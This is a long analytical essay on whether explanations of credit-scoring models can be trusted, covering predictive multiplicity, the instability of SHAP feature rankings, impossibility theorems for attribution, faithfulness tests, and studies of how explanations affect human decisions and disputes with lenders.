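A record can show that a step happened without showing that it was right. *From Traceability to Justifiability* describes a release process that approved an AI system even though the field identifying the system was empty in all 14 evidence records, so the evidence couldn't show which system it described. The paper proposes an automatic check that blocks a release unless the tested system is the one going live, the evidence comes from that system, and someone with the right authority approved it in the right order. This would catch an outdated test, but it couldn't detect whether the approver had read the results beforehand. Ojewale and colleagues likewise accept that an audit trail shows the order of events without showing that one caused another.

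Defenders can reply that judging the conduct is the forum's job. This seems right, but then their view works only where a regulator, court or auditor has the time and expertise to read the records.

Outcome tests can miss errors in single cases. Suppose a lender assesses 10,000 men and 10,000 women, and the credit bureau has wrongly added missed payments to the files of 50 people in each group. Because the mistakes affect both groups equally, comparing refusal rates would probably not reveal them, and 100 people would still have false records. Even when a test shows that a lender refuses too many women, it can't show that any particular woman should have got a loan. Individuals need to see their own inputs and have someone rerun their case. Explanations can help when there are many inputs. An applicant can easily check three, but someone with more than 130, as in COMPAS, would benefit from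 a ranking that suggests which to check first.

The lender may also lack the evidence it needs. According to Jankov and Piernot, EU law is getting clearer about which organisation bears the legal duty, but that organisation often doesn't hold the records needed to reconstruct the decision. Its software supplier, cloud provider and model vendor may each hold some of them. Singh and colleagues warned in 2019 that organisations usually lose sight of data once it crosses a technical or organisational boundary.

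Ojewale and colleagues suggest that vendors publish signed references to entries in their own logs, along with version numbers and hashes. A lender could later check that the vendor hadn't altered an entry, without seeing any trade secrets. But someone would still need access to the entry to judge what the vendor did. Publishing proof where outsiders can check it can also be difficult. *From Traceability to Justifiability* examined 15 public software projects that had adopted tools for proving where their releases came from. An outsider could check that proof on the release pages of only seven, five of which passed.

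A lender has the most power to fix this before it signs a contract. It could require the vendor to keep old model versions available for as long as applicants can complain, and to open its logs to an auditor. If no vendor would agree, the lender would have a strong reason to use a model it can store and rerun itself, even if that model predicts slightly less well.

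## Whether there is one right answer about which feature mattered most

With good records, a lender can rerun a refused application on the exact model it used. But a different model might have fitted the same past loans just as well and pointed to a different reason for the refusal. This can happen even when the models are formulas that anyone can read.

Suppose a lender measures income u and debt burden v on standard scales, where 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Nearly everyone with a low income has an equally high debt burden, so v = −u. Two analysts fit a score to the same loans and get different formulas:

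score A = 1.0u − 0.2v

score B = 0.2u − 1.0v

Whenever v = −u, both formulas equal 1.2u, so an applicant with u = −1 and v = 1 scores −1.2 on either. In formula A, income contributes −1.0 and debt −0.2; in formula B, these values are swapped. A refusal letter based on either formula would describe that formula accurately, and the past loans give the lender almost no reason to prefer one.

The formulas do disagree about the few people who break the pattern. Someone with a low income and little debt (u = −1, v = −1) scores −0.8 on A and 0.8 on B. With a cut-off of 0, the lender would refuse this person using A and approve them using B.

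### Models that fit equally well

Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The statistician Leo Breiman brought the term into machine learning in 2001. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition of a Rashomon set: all the models of some type whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best one's. If the best model has an error rate of 10% and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set includes every model with an error rate of up to 11%. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026), a paper on auditing, measures the tolerance from a reference model instead, which could be the model the organisation already runs.

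In 2020, Charles Marx and colleagues introduced two measures of predictive multiplicity, or how much such models disagree about individual cases. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least two of the models disagree. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that could change if the organisation switched to a rival model. Suppose a lender has made decisions on 100 applicants, and one rival model would reverse three of them while a second would reverse four others. The ambiguity is 7% and the discrepancy is 4%.

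Earlier work cited in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) found that predictions vary most near the cut-off, and that this variation disproportionately affects minority groups. A lender can estimate how much predictions vary with fairly little computation. In one comparison in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), a small but diverse set of models gave nearly the same ambiguity as about two million decision trees.

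Apicella and colleagues trained neural networks in pools of 100 on five datasets. Within each pool, they varied only one of three things: the random starting weights, the order of the training data, or which units the software randomly switched off during training. Varying the starting weights often produced smaller Rashomon sets but more disagreement about predictions, even though adding models to a set can't lower its ambiguity. Apicella and colleagues also compared attribution scores for networks that made the same prediction about the same case. On tabular data, networks with different starting weights generally shared the fewest top features. The researchers warn that different attributions don't prove that the networks compute their answers differently.

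The answer can also depend on which types of model an analyst considers. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) compares a Rashomon set of decision trees with a set that mixes several types of model. The importance of one feature about prior offences was near 0 or 1 in most of the trees, but between 0.25 and 0.6 in many models in the mixed set.

### The Attribution Impossibility

In May 2026, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that a ranking of correlated features can't have all three of these properties:

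- Faithful: if a model gives one feature a higher score than another, the ranking puts that feature first.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

The proof assumes that the procedure can produce one model that scores income higher than debt and another that scores debt higher than income. Suppose a ranking has all three properties. Because it is complete, it puts one of the two first, say income. Because it is stable, it puts income first for every model, including the one that scores debt higher. But a faithful ranking must put debt first for that model, which is a contradiction. The same contradiction follows if the ranking puts debt first.

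The researchers checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. While writing their wider theory in Lean, they also found and fixed two inconsistencies in its original assumptions.

The proof is sound, so its relevance depends on how often its assumption holds. Caraker and colleagues show that it holds when two features play interchangeable roles in the data. An analyst could then take any good model, swap the two features, and get an equally accurate model with the scores reversed. Real features are rarely interchangeable. If income predicts repayment much better than debt does, every good model may rank income first, however strongly the two are correlated. The paper's subtitle is therefore too broad in saying that no ranking has all three properties "under collinearity", meaning strong correlation.

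In the paper's experiments, the researchers retrained boosted trees 50 times on measurements of breast tumours. Two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in the importance ranking 48% of the time. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, swapped only 2% of the time because one feature was clearly more important.

It is less clear how much two features must differ before their order becomes stable. In simulated data with correlations of 0.5 and 0.7, the order stopped changing once the features' true effects differed by 0.2. At a correlation of 0.9, the same difference produced a flip rate of 48% in one of the paper's experiments and 0% in another.

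### How lopsided the scores become

Boosted trees can exaggerate the gap between two similar features. Each new tree fits the errors that earlier trees left. If the first tree splits on income, it also captures whatever debt has in common with income, which leaves less for debt to explain. With a correlation of ρ, only a share 1 − ρ² of the variation in debt is separate from income. Caraker and colleagues assume that later trees use debt in proportion to this remainder, which gives

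income's score / debt's score = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

At ρ = 0.8, the ratio is 1 / 0.36, or about 2.8. If the first tree had happened to split on debt, debt would have scored higher instead. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) adds that training each tree on a random subset of features weakens this advantage but doesn't remove it.

The researchers tested the formula by counting how often trees split on the favoured feature compared with the others in its group.

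| Correlation | Formula | One split per tree | Depth 3 | Depth 6 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.65 | 2.23 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 1.74 | 2.28 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 | 2.49 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 | 2.62 |

The formula correctly predicts that the ratio tends to rise with correlation, but at high correlations the predicted ratio is far too large. Caraker and colleagues call it an order-of-magnitude prediction, which overstates its accuracy when the formula gives 10 and the ratio for the trees is 1.3. The impossibility proof doesn't depend on the formula.

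The ratio is different for other models. Lasso is a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets many to exactly zero. In the paper's analysis, it keeps one feature from each correlated group and drops the rest, so the ratio is infinite. In practice it can keep several, especially when the correlation is moderate. A random forest grows its trees independently, so no feature gains a lasting advantage from coming first, and the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. That makes the scores fairer but doesn't necessarily make their order stable, since a ratio of 1.01 in one forest could easily be 0.99 in the next. The researchers didn't test their predictions for Lasso or random forests in experiments.

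### How often this happens

Caraker and colleagues also trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets, using different random seeds. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for any pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, more than 10% of the models ranked the two in the less common order. By this measure, 52 of the datasets (68%) were unstable.

This figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a dataset counted if even one pair of features was unstable, however little either feature mattered. A dataset with 100 features has 4,950 pairs. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for larger ones, and part of that increase must come from having more pairs to check. The survey did not measure how often retraining changes the "most important feature", although the paper's introduction says this happens in 68% of the datasets.

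Two of their lending studies gave very different results. The first simulated 10,000 loan applications with eight features, five of which were types of income, such as salary, bonus and overtime. The researchers trained 25 boosted-tree models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the top reason depended on the model. But the most common swap was between salary and bonus, and a letter that gave "income" as the reason would have been the same in both cases. The second study used 32,581 real loans from Lending Club. Applicants' ages had a correlation of 0.86 with the length of their credit histories, but the researchers found no unstable pairs.

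A lender therefore can't tell from correlations alone whether its reasons are unstable. It has to retrain its own model several times and look.

### Averaging over many models

If no ranking can have all three properties, someone has to give one up. Caraker and colleagues would give up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains perhaps 25 models with different seeds and averages each feature's SHAP scores across them. To decide whether two features are tied, they calculate

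Z = average gap / (standard deviation of the gap / √number of models)

and treat the pair as tied if Z is below 1.96. Suppose income scores 0.03 higher than debt on average, and the gap has a standard deviation of 0.1 across 25 models. Then Z = 0.03 / (0.1 / 5) = 1.5, so the two are tied. With 100 models and the same figures, Z would be 3 and income would rank first. A tie therefore means that these models couldn't separate the features, which is weaker than showing that they matter equally.

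On simulated data, averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate for correlated features from 16–19% to 3–4%. Closely matched features need more models. For the two measures of tumour size, averages of 25 models still disagreed about 30% of the time, and the researchers' formula suggests using about 120. They report no disagreement with 50 models, but they had only 50 to draw from, so this result means little.

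Training 25 versions of a model to explain one of them is affordable for a boosted-tree model trained on a table of loans, but not for a large language model.

A more basic objection is that the average describes a family of models, and the lender used only one of them. If the lender used formula B, debt counted five times as much as income in the refusal, and a letter calling the two reasons equal would misdescribe the decision. Caraker and colleagues recommend that refusal letters list the reasons as tied, because the tie would still hold after the model was retrained. It seems better to tell the applicant what the model in use did, and to add that equally good models would have put more weight on income. The paper recommends something similar for engineers debugging a deployed model, which is to report that model's scores with a warning about instability.

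### One deployed model

An applicant who asks why a lender's model refused them is asking about one model, so the answer doesn't have to hold for others. The theorem therefore allows a ranking that is both faithful and complete. Caraker and colleagues accept this and say that the instability appears when someone retrains, audits or compares models. The analyst still has to choose a baseline and a method.

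The theorem matters for claims that go beyond the deployed model. A lender might say that income predicts repayment better than debt does, which is a claim about the data. It might say that its way of building models relies mainly on income, which is a claim about the procedure. Or it might tell an applicant that debt is the main obstacle, knowing that it will replace the model before they reapply. Scores from one model are weak evidence for any of these claims if the features are correlated and similarly important.

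Caraker and colleagues say that a SHAP audit looking for a stand-in for a protected trait, such as postcode for race, can amount to a coin flip. This applies when two auditors each train their own copy of the model. If both examined the stored file the lender used, with the same exact method and settings, they would get the same scores.

Even with one fixed model, approximate methods can give different answers on different runs. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran SHAP on the same models and cases, each time filling in absent features from a new random sample of 100 past cases. For a deep network trained on a large credit dataset, two runs gave different top features 42.9% of the time. On two smaller datasets, the top feature stayed the same in about 96% to 97% of runs. The scores changed very little, but a small change can reorder features whose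 scores are almost equal.

More computation should reduce this problem, which TreeSHAP doesn't have. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 cases, or roughly ten seconds each. A lender could spend several minutes explaining a refusal. Replacing the random sample with a fixed summary of the data is a worse solution. It made the answers much more repeatable, but on the large credit dataset the top three features differed substantially from those computed with the full data in 78% to 90% of comparisons.

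### When methods disagree

Analysts often run several attribution methods on the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most of them cared about which features ranked highest, and about those features' order and signs. All but one said the raw scores from different methods weren't comparable.

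The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets of tables, text and images. One of their measures was the share of top features that two methods have in common. This share can look high when there are few features. On COMPAS data with seven features, any two lists of the top five must share at least three, so the lowest possible agreement is 60%. Stricter measures showed more disagreement. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same positions. For images, LIME and SHAP scored whole patches and had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input, scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

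Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. On tabular data, Krishna and colleagues found that plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradients multiplied by the input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two groups disagreed with each other. The invented lender's formula shows why. Its gradients are its weights, which put missed payments (0.6) ahead of income (0.5). Multiplying them by the refused applicant's values gives 1.2 for missed payments and 1.5 for income, which puts income ahead. The first ranking compares the effects of one more unit of each feature, and the second compares the features' contributions relative to a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients would give the same contributions. Both rankings are correct, but an analyst who didn't know the difference might think one was wrong.

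To find out how people choose between explanations, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for a network trained on COMPAS data. In 68% of responses, participants said the two mostly or completely disagreed. When they had to decide which to rely on, they chose SHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option and gradients multiplied by the input 7% of the time. A third of the reasons they gave were about the method's general merits, such as its theory or how recent it was, and nearly another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better.

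Fourteen participants said they met such disagreements in their own work. Half of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful. These numbers are small, but the reliance on intuition is worrying because an analyst who expects a model to be fair may think an explanation is wrong when it shows the model relying on race.

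*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This could make analysts' work easier, but two methods can agree and both be wrong, so analysts still need to check the explanations against the model.

### What would settle it

The lender can explain a refusal by applying a method and baseline, both fixed in advance, to the stored model. If the top reason still changes between runs, it can use a larger sample and, if that doesn't help, report a tie. Before replacing the model, it can run last year's refused applicants through the old and new versions and count how many would get a different reason. To make a claim about its training procedure, it can retrain the model many times and report how often each feature comes first.

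To find out whether income or debt predicts repayment better, the lender in the example at the start of this section needs to know what happens to people with low incomes and little debt. More attribution scores would not show this. If the lender converts scores to probabilities as before, formula A gives these people a 31% chance of repaying and formula B gives them 69%. The lender could approve 200 such applicants and see how many repay. About 62 should repay if A is right and about 138 if B is right. The result would show which feature predicts repayment better, but not whether paying off debt makes anyone more likely to repay.

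## Whether attribution scores report what a deep model does

With the invented lender's formula, anyone can check a table of contributions against the weights. A deep network has no such list of true contributions, so researchers test indirectly whether its attribution scores are faithful. They scramble the network, plant a known cue, delete the inputs that scored highest, or compare the scores with the measured effects of changing the inputs. Each test can expose some bad explanations but can also mislead.

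### Scrambling the network

A heatmap that shows what an image network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer starting from the output, and compared the heatmaps before and after. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and compared the heatmaps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

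Plain gradients passed both tests, and so did Grad-CAM, which scores regions of a picture using the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of gradients that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its heatmaps hardly changed however many layers the researchers randomised, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without any training.

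With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible in the heatmap after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, which preserves the picture's structure. But the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately. Someone judging the heatmap by eye could easily have trusted an explanation of a network that had lost most of its training.

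Passing this test shows only that the scores depend on the weights in some way. Failing it is also less conclusive than it first seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images. If a picture contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object, so similar heatmaps would be correct. The researchers therefore put two objects in each picture, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these pictures. Its heatmaps highlighted whichever object determined the label and differed visibly from a random network's.

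The researchers also planted a cue in those pictures, so they knew which object the label depended on. This is the closest anyone can get to knowing the right explanation in advance. But a network may learn a different trace of the cue than the researchers intended, and a method that finds one obvious digit may still fail on a credit model that combines hundreds of weak signals.

### Deleting what scored highest

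Another approach is to delete the inputs with the highest scores and measure how far the output falls. But a photograph with grey patches in place of the deleted pixels is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall for that reason, even if those pixels mattered little.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how serious this problem is. Their network correctly classified 76.7% of photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a flat average colour, its accuracy dropped to 0.5%. But a new network trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the information was still there, and the first network had failed mainly because the damaged pictures were unfamiliar.

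One proposed test is to delete the top-scored pixels from every training and test picture, retrain the model from scratch, and then measure its accuracy. On three large photo collections, deleting the pixels chosen by gradients, guided backpropagation or integrated gradients lowered accuracy no more than deleting random ones. Two methods that combine the scores from 15 noisy copies of each picture did much better, but plain averaging of those scores did worse than using a single set.

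Retraining creates a different problem, because the new network isn't the one being explained. Suppose income and debt carry the same information and a lender's network uses only debt. A faithful method would score debt highest, but a network retrained without debt could use income and predict just as well, which would make the faithful score look wrong. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also found that the test is biased towards blurry heatmaps.

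A developer can avoid both problems by training the original model to handle deletions. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds this into its definition of faithfulness. The scores must predict the effects of a stated set of interventions within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have covered those interventions. For a language model, that could mean training on text with some words masked. Gradient methods fail this definition because they describe only tiny changes, and deletion methods fail it on ordinary models because the altered inputs are unfamiliar. The definition is useful to someone building a new model, but it doesn't help an auditor examining an ordinary one.

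### Comparing scores with measured effects

The most direct test uses the scores to predict what will happen when the inputs change, then changes them and looks. One such measure, called infidelity, is

average of (predicted change in output − actual change)²

where the prediction multiplies each feature's score by the amount the feature changed and adds up the results. Xie and Al-Moubayed's comparison of SHAP scores with interventions on a language model's internal features, which found weak agreement, was also a direct test of this kind.

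The result depends on which changes the tester tries, and large changes can again produce strange cases. It also depends on what the scores are supposed to mean. The weights in the invented lender's formula have an infidelity of exactly 0. The contributions in the refusal letter are equally true of the formula, but their infidelity is not 0 because they describe the applicant's distance from a baseline.

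### Tests that contradict each other

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that infidelity and two common deletion measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency is how much of the prediction survives when only the features named in the explanation are kept, and comprehensiveness is how much of it disappears when those features are deleted.

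These two can conflict. Suppose a network estimates a 90% chance of default for anyone with both low income and high debt, 50% for anyone else with missed payments, and 0% for everybody else. An applicant has all three problems, and deleting a problem means replacing it with a healthy value.

| Explanation | Estimate if only this problem remains | Estimate if only this problem is deleted |
|---|---|---|
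| Missed payments | 50% | 90% |
| High debt | 0% | 50% |

"Missed payments" scores higher on sufficiency because it would produce a fairly high estimate even alone. "High debt" scores higher on comprehensiveness because deleting "missed payments" changes nothing. Both measurements are correct, since sufficiency measures what a feature produces alone and comprehensiveness measures what changes when it is deleted.

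Real comparisons have the same problem. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) compares one pair of attribution methods on about 1,480 cases, using nine measures of quality. Two measures favoured one method, three favoured the other, and four showed no reliable difference. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

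Shanklin and colleagues think faithfulness is a real requirement, but that researchers still have to choose what the explanation claims about the model, which altered cases bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. They argue that the explanation's purpose has to justify those choices. This seems right, so a regulator learns very little from a lender's claim that "our explanations are faithful" unless the lender also says which test it used and why.

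### Bilodeau's theorem

People often read a positive score as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero as a sign that the feature makes no difference. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for flexible models neither conclusion follows. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

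- Complete: the scores add up to the whole change from the baseline, as Shapley's efficiency axiom requires.
- Linear: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. An example with a single feature shows most simply why they fail. Suppose two networks estimate the chance of repayment from income alone, measured in thousands of euros a month. The applicant earns 3 and the baseline is someone who earns 6.

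| Income | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 35% | 40% | 45% | 60% |
| Network B | 45% | 40% | 35% | 60% |

Completeness forces income's score to be 40 − 60 = −20 percentage points for both networks, but a €500 raise would help the applicant under network A and hurt them under network B. Nobody could tell from the score which network the lender was using.

The proof generalises this example. Choose any behaviour near the applicant and any score. A flexible enough network can behave that way locally and then bend, somewhere between the applicant and the baseline, by exactly the amount needed to produce that score. So for any two local behaviours, such as rising and falling, there are networks that behave differently but get the same score. Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a test that uses the score to choose between the two behaviours:

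specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the test's worst-case chance of being right when the model behaves one way, and specificity is its worst-case chance of being right when the model behaves the other way. Their sum can't exceed 1, which is the sum a coin flip achieves.

A linear model's output changes at a constant rate. If it gives 40% at an income of €3,000 and 60% at €6,000, it must rise by about 6.7 points for every extra €1,000, whatever the applicant's income. The attribution score and the baseline together determine the weight, so the theorem does not affect linear regression. For the logistic regression in the loan example, the same holds for the model's output before the lender converts it to a probability.

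The theorem is about the worst case, and the functions that trained networks learn might curve less than the proof allows. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and compared several methods' scores with how the output changed when they moved one feature by up to 10% of its range. In almost every experiment, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing at whether raising the feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to it at all. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on the three image datasets. The image result is weaker evidence against heatmaps than it seems, because the test moved one pixel at a time and people look for shapes in heatmaps.

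Bilodeau and colleagues point out that anyone who can run the model can answer such questions without attribution, by changing the feature and looking at the output. They calculate how many runs this takes if the output can't change faster than the input. Suppose an auditor wants to detect whether moving a feature by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. By their formula, each random trial has at least a 40% chance of exposing such a change, so five trials have at least a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵). For ten features that may act together, they estimate about 20,000 trials. That is practical for a loan model, but the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of features, so nobody could test every combination of pixels.

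None of this makes a SHAP score false. The −20 points in the example correctly describe the gap between the applicant and the baseline, but they don't predict the effect of a raise.

### A test on credit models

In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), the nonprofit research centre FinRegLab and researchers from Stanford's business school tested explanation tools that lenders can buy. They used credit-bureau records of credit-card applicants to build several models that predict default, including a logistic regression with a few features, and boosted trees and a large neural network with 652 features each. They then selected 3,000 applicants with a predicted risk above 10% and treated them as refused. For every refusal, five companies' tools and four open-source versions each listed four features as reasons.

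Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers used two indirect tests. In the first, they looked for other applicants who closely matched the refused person on the four named features. If those features accounted for the refusal, the model should refuse these applicants too. In the second, they changed the four features in the applicant's favour and checked whether the model would approve. The table gives averages for tools of each type.

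| | Look-alikes approved, logistic regression | Look-alikes approved, complex models | Refusals reversed, logistic regression | Refusals reversed, complex models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, using only features that raised the risk | 9% | 4% | 9% | 13% |
| LIME | 18% | 28% | 16% | 3% |
| Four random features | 27% | 33% | 2% | 2% |

On the complex models, these SHAP tools were clearly the best on both tests, and LIME was only a little better than random. On the logistic regression, LIME reversed more refusals than SHAP, perhaps because LIME fits a linear model and the logistic regression was close to linear.

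The SHAP results depended heavily on whether the software took account of a score's sign. Two other SHAP tools ranked features only by the size of their scores, and on the complex models about 19% of their look-alikes were approved, compared with 4% for the SHAP tools in the table. This is probably because a feature that counted strongly in someone's favour can have a large score without being a reason for refusing them. Two of the three LIME tools also ignored the sign, so the table isn't a clean comparison of LIME with SHAP, but even the best LIME tool had 20% of its look-alikes approved.

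A feature that the model ignores can still do well on the look-alike test if it closely tracks one that the model uses. The researchers therefore also changed the features most closely correlated with the named ones. On the complex models, changing the features named by the SHAP tools in the table always lowered the predicted risk more than changing the correlated features did. For LIME, this was true only 56% of the time.

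Agreement between tools was modest. Pairs of SHAP tools in the table shared an average of 2.4 of their four features on the logistic regression and 1.8 on the complex models. Pairs of LIME tools shared 1.1 and 0.3. When the researchers sorted the features into 14 families, such as loan balance or severe delinquency, agreement on the complex models rose to 2.3 for SHAP and 1.5 for LIME. Some of this increase must be chance, because two lists are more likely to overlap when there are only 14 families to choose from. But refusal letters usually give broad reasons, so agreement on families may be enough for that purpose.

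The study also tested whether the tools could find realistic changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. For the logistic regression, the suggested changes worked for 80% of applicants on average, with about eight changes each. For the large neural network, they worked for only 27%, with an average of 137 changes. The most successful tool reversed 73% of the network's refusals, but it suggested 538 changes per person, too many to use as advice.

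These results are compatible with Bilodeau and colleagues' finding that SHAP is close to guessing, because FinRegLab's test was easier in one respect. Most of the 652 features had little effect, so a tool could beat random choice just by finding a few that mattered. Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether SHAP could predict how the output would respond to a small change in one given feature. The two studies suggest that SHAP is useful for choosing which features of a credit model to examine, but unreliable for predicting what a change to one of them would do.

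### When the explainer has something to lose

The companies in FinRegLab's study had a strong incentive to give good answers, but a lender writing to someone who may sue for discrimination has other interests. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that post-hoc explanations are useful when the explainer and the recipient share the same interests, as when developers debug their own model, but unsuitable when those interests conflict.

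They argue that a lender can influence its explanations by choosing the method, its settings, the reference data and the model, and can defend each choice as reasonable. In one example, replacing a reference group of similar people with the whole population moved almost all the attribution from one feature to another. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. The lender could pick the one that was hardest to challenge and still say nothing false. An organisation can also make its explanations misleading on purpose.

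A lender could also exploit the choice of test. Shanklin and colleagues reconstruct the test implicit in a US bank's proposed method for choosing the reasons in refusal notices, which ranks possible notices by the average Shapley score of their reasons. They find that the purpose of the notices justifies some of the bank's choices but leaves others open, so a lender could make those choices by picking whichever measure its explanations happened to pass.

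A lender that fixed its method, baseline and test in advance would still choose its model. Bordt and colleagues compared a linear regression and a random forest that agreed on 94% of predictions. The two models' SHAP explanations could differ considerably even where the predictions matched. An examiner with all the code and data would still struggle to show that a lender should have used one model rather than the other. Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research on readable models in disputes.

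Bordt and colleagues also argue that an examiner has little use for the lender's explanations. To check whether an explanation has anything to do with the model, she must be able to submit cases to the model. With that access, she can test the decisions for discrimination directly, using a dataset of her own choosing, and Bordt and colleagues conclude that this makes the explanations useless.

This argument is convincing for explanations the lender chose, but it goes too far if it means attribution methods can't help the examiner. She can't try every combination of 652 features, and FinRegLab's results suggest that SHAP could give her a good shortlist. She could compute the scores herself with her own baseline, then alter the top features and see whether the decision changes. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation methods, as long as she designs and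 runs them. An applicant who can't query the model has to rely on the lender's account, or on an examiner who can query it.

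## Whether explanations help people judge and contest decisions

A faithful explanation can still be useless to the person who gets it. It should help a loan officer who takes a model's advice make better decisions than the advice alone would. It should help a reviewer notice when the model is wrong, and help a refused applicant find out whether the refusal was a mistake and then convince someone who can reverse it. An explanation that makes people trust a good model more may help the loan officer, but it could also make the reviewer less alert and the applicant less willing to complain.

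### People who take a model's advice

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 33 experiments in which people made yes-or-no decisions. About 7,706 people took part in comparisons of AI advice with and without explanations, and about 4,589 in comparisons of explained AI advice with no advice.

| Comparison | Effect on accuracy, in standard deviations |
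|---|---|
| Explained advice against no advice | 0.52 |
| Explained against unexplained advice, all experiments | 0.09 |
| Only experiments with a low risk of bias | 0.05 |
| Only experiments with a high risk of bias | 0.28 |
| Only feature attributions | 0.11 |
| Only similar examples | 0.07 |
| Only counterfactuals | −0.02 |

An effect of 0.09 means that a randomly chosen person with explanations would do better than a randomly chosen person without them about 52 or 53 times in 100, so most of the benefit comes from the advice itself. In the most careful experiments, the effect of explanations could easily be zero, and the differences between types of explanation could be due to chance. After Haag set aside five unusual results, the average effect was 0.10 and the remaining results varied little more than chance would produce, so the effect looks small nearly everywhere in these experiments.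 Haag nevertheless concludes that the value of explanations depends heavily on the setting.

Newer experiments mostly fit this pattern. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of questions correctly alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, although their confidence rose. They knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time, so they would probably have done better by copying its answers. The test statistics imply a sample of only about 27, which is too small to rule out a modest benefit from explanations.

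*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding written explanations to a model's advice raised the odds of a correct decision by 16%. The share of correct decisions rose by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in its two comparisons. The result only just passed a one-sided significance test, and the margin of error runs from no effect to a 33% increase in the odds.

Explanations can help only if they contain something the person doesn't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments from this angle. Explanations helped people spot deceptive text. They barely helped people judge whether a text was positive or negative, because they added little that readers couldn't see for themselves. A loan officer with the applicant's file open might likewise learn little from hearing that missed payments lowered the score.

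Results in medicine seem more encouraging. According to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, 23 of the 34 studies that measured clinicians' decisions reported an improvement. But in one of its main examples, doctors' accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% when they got AI assistance that included heatmaps, and the assistance might have had the same effect without the heatmaps. Counting favourable studies also ignores how large each effect was.

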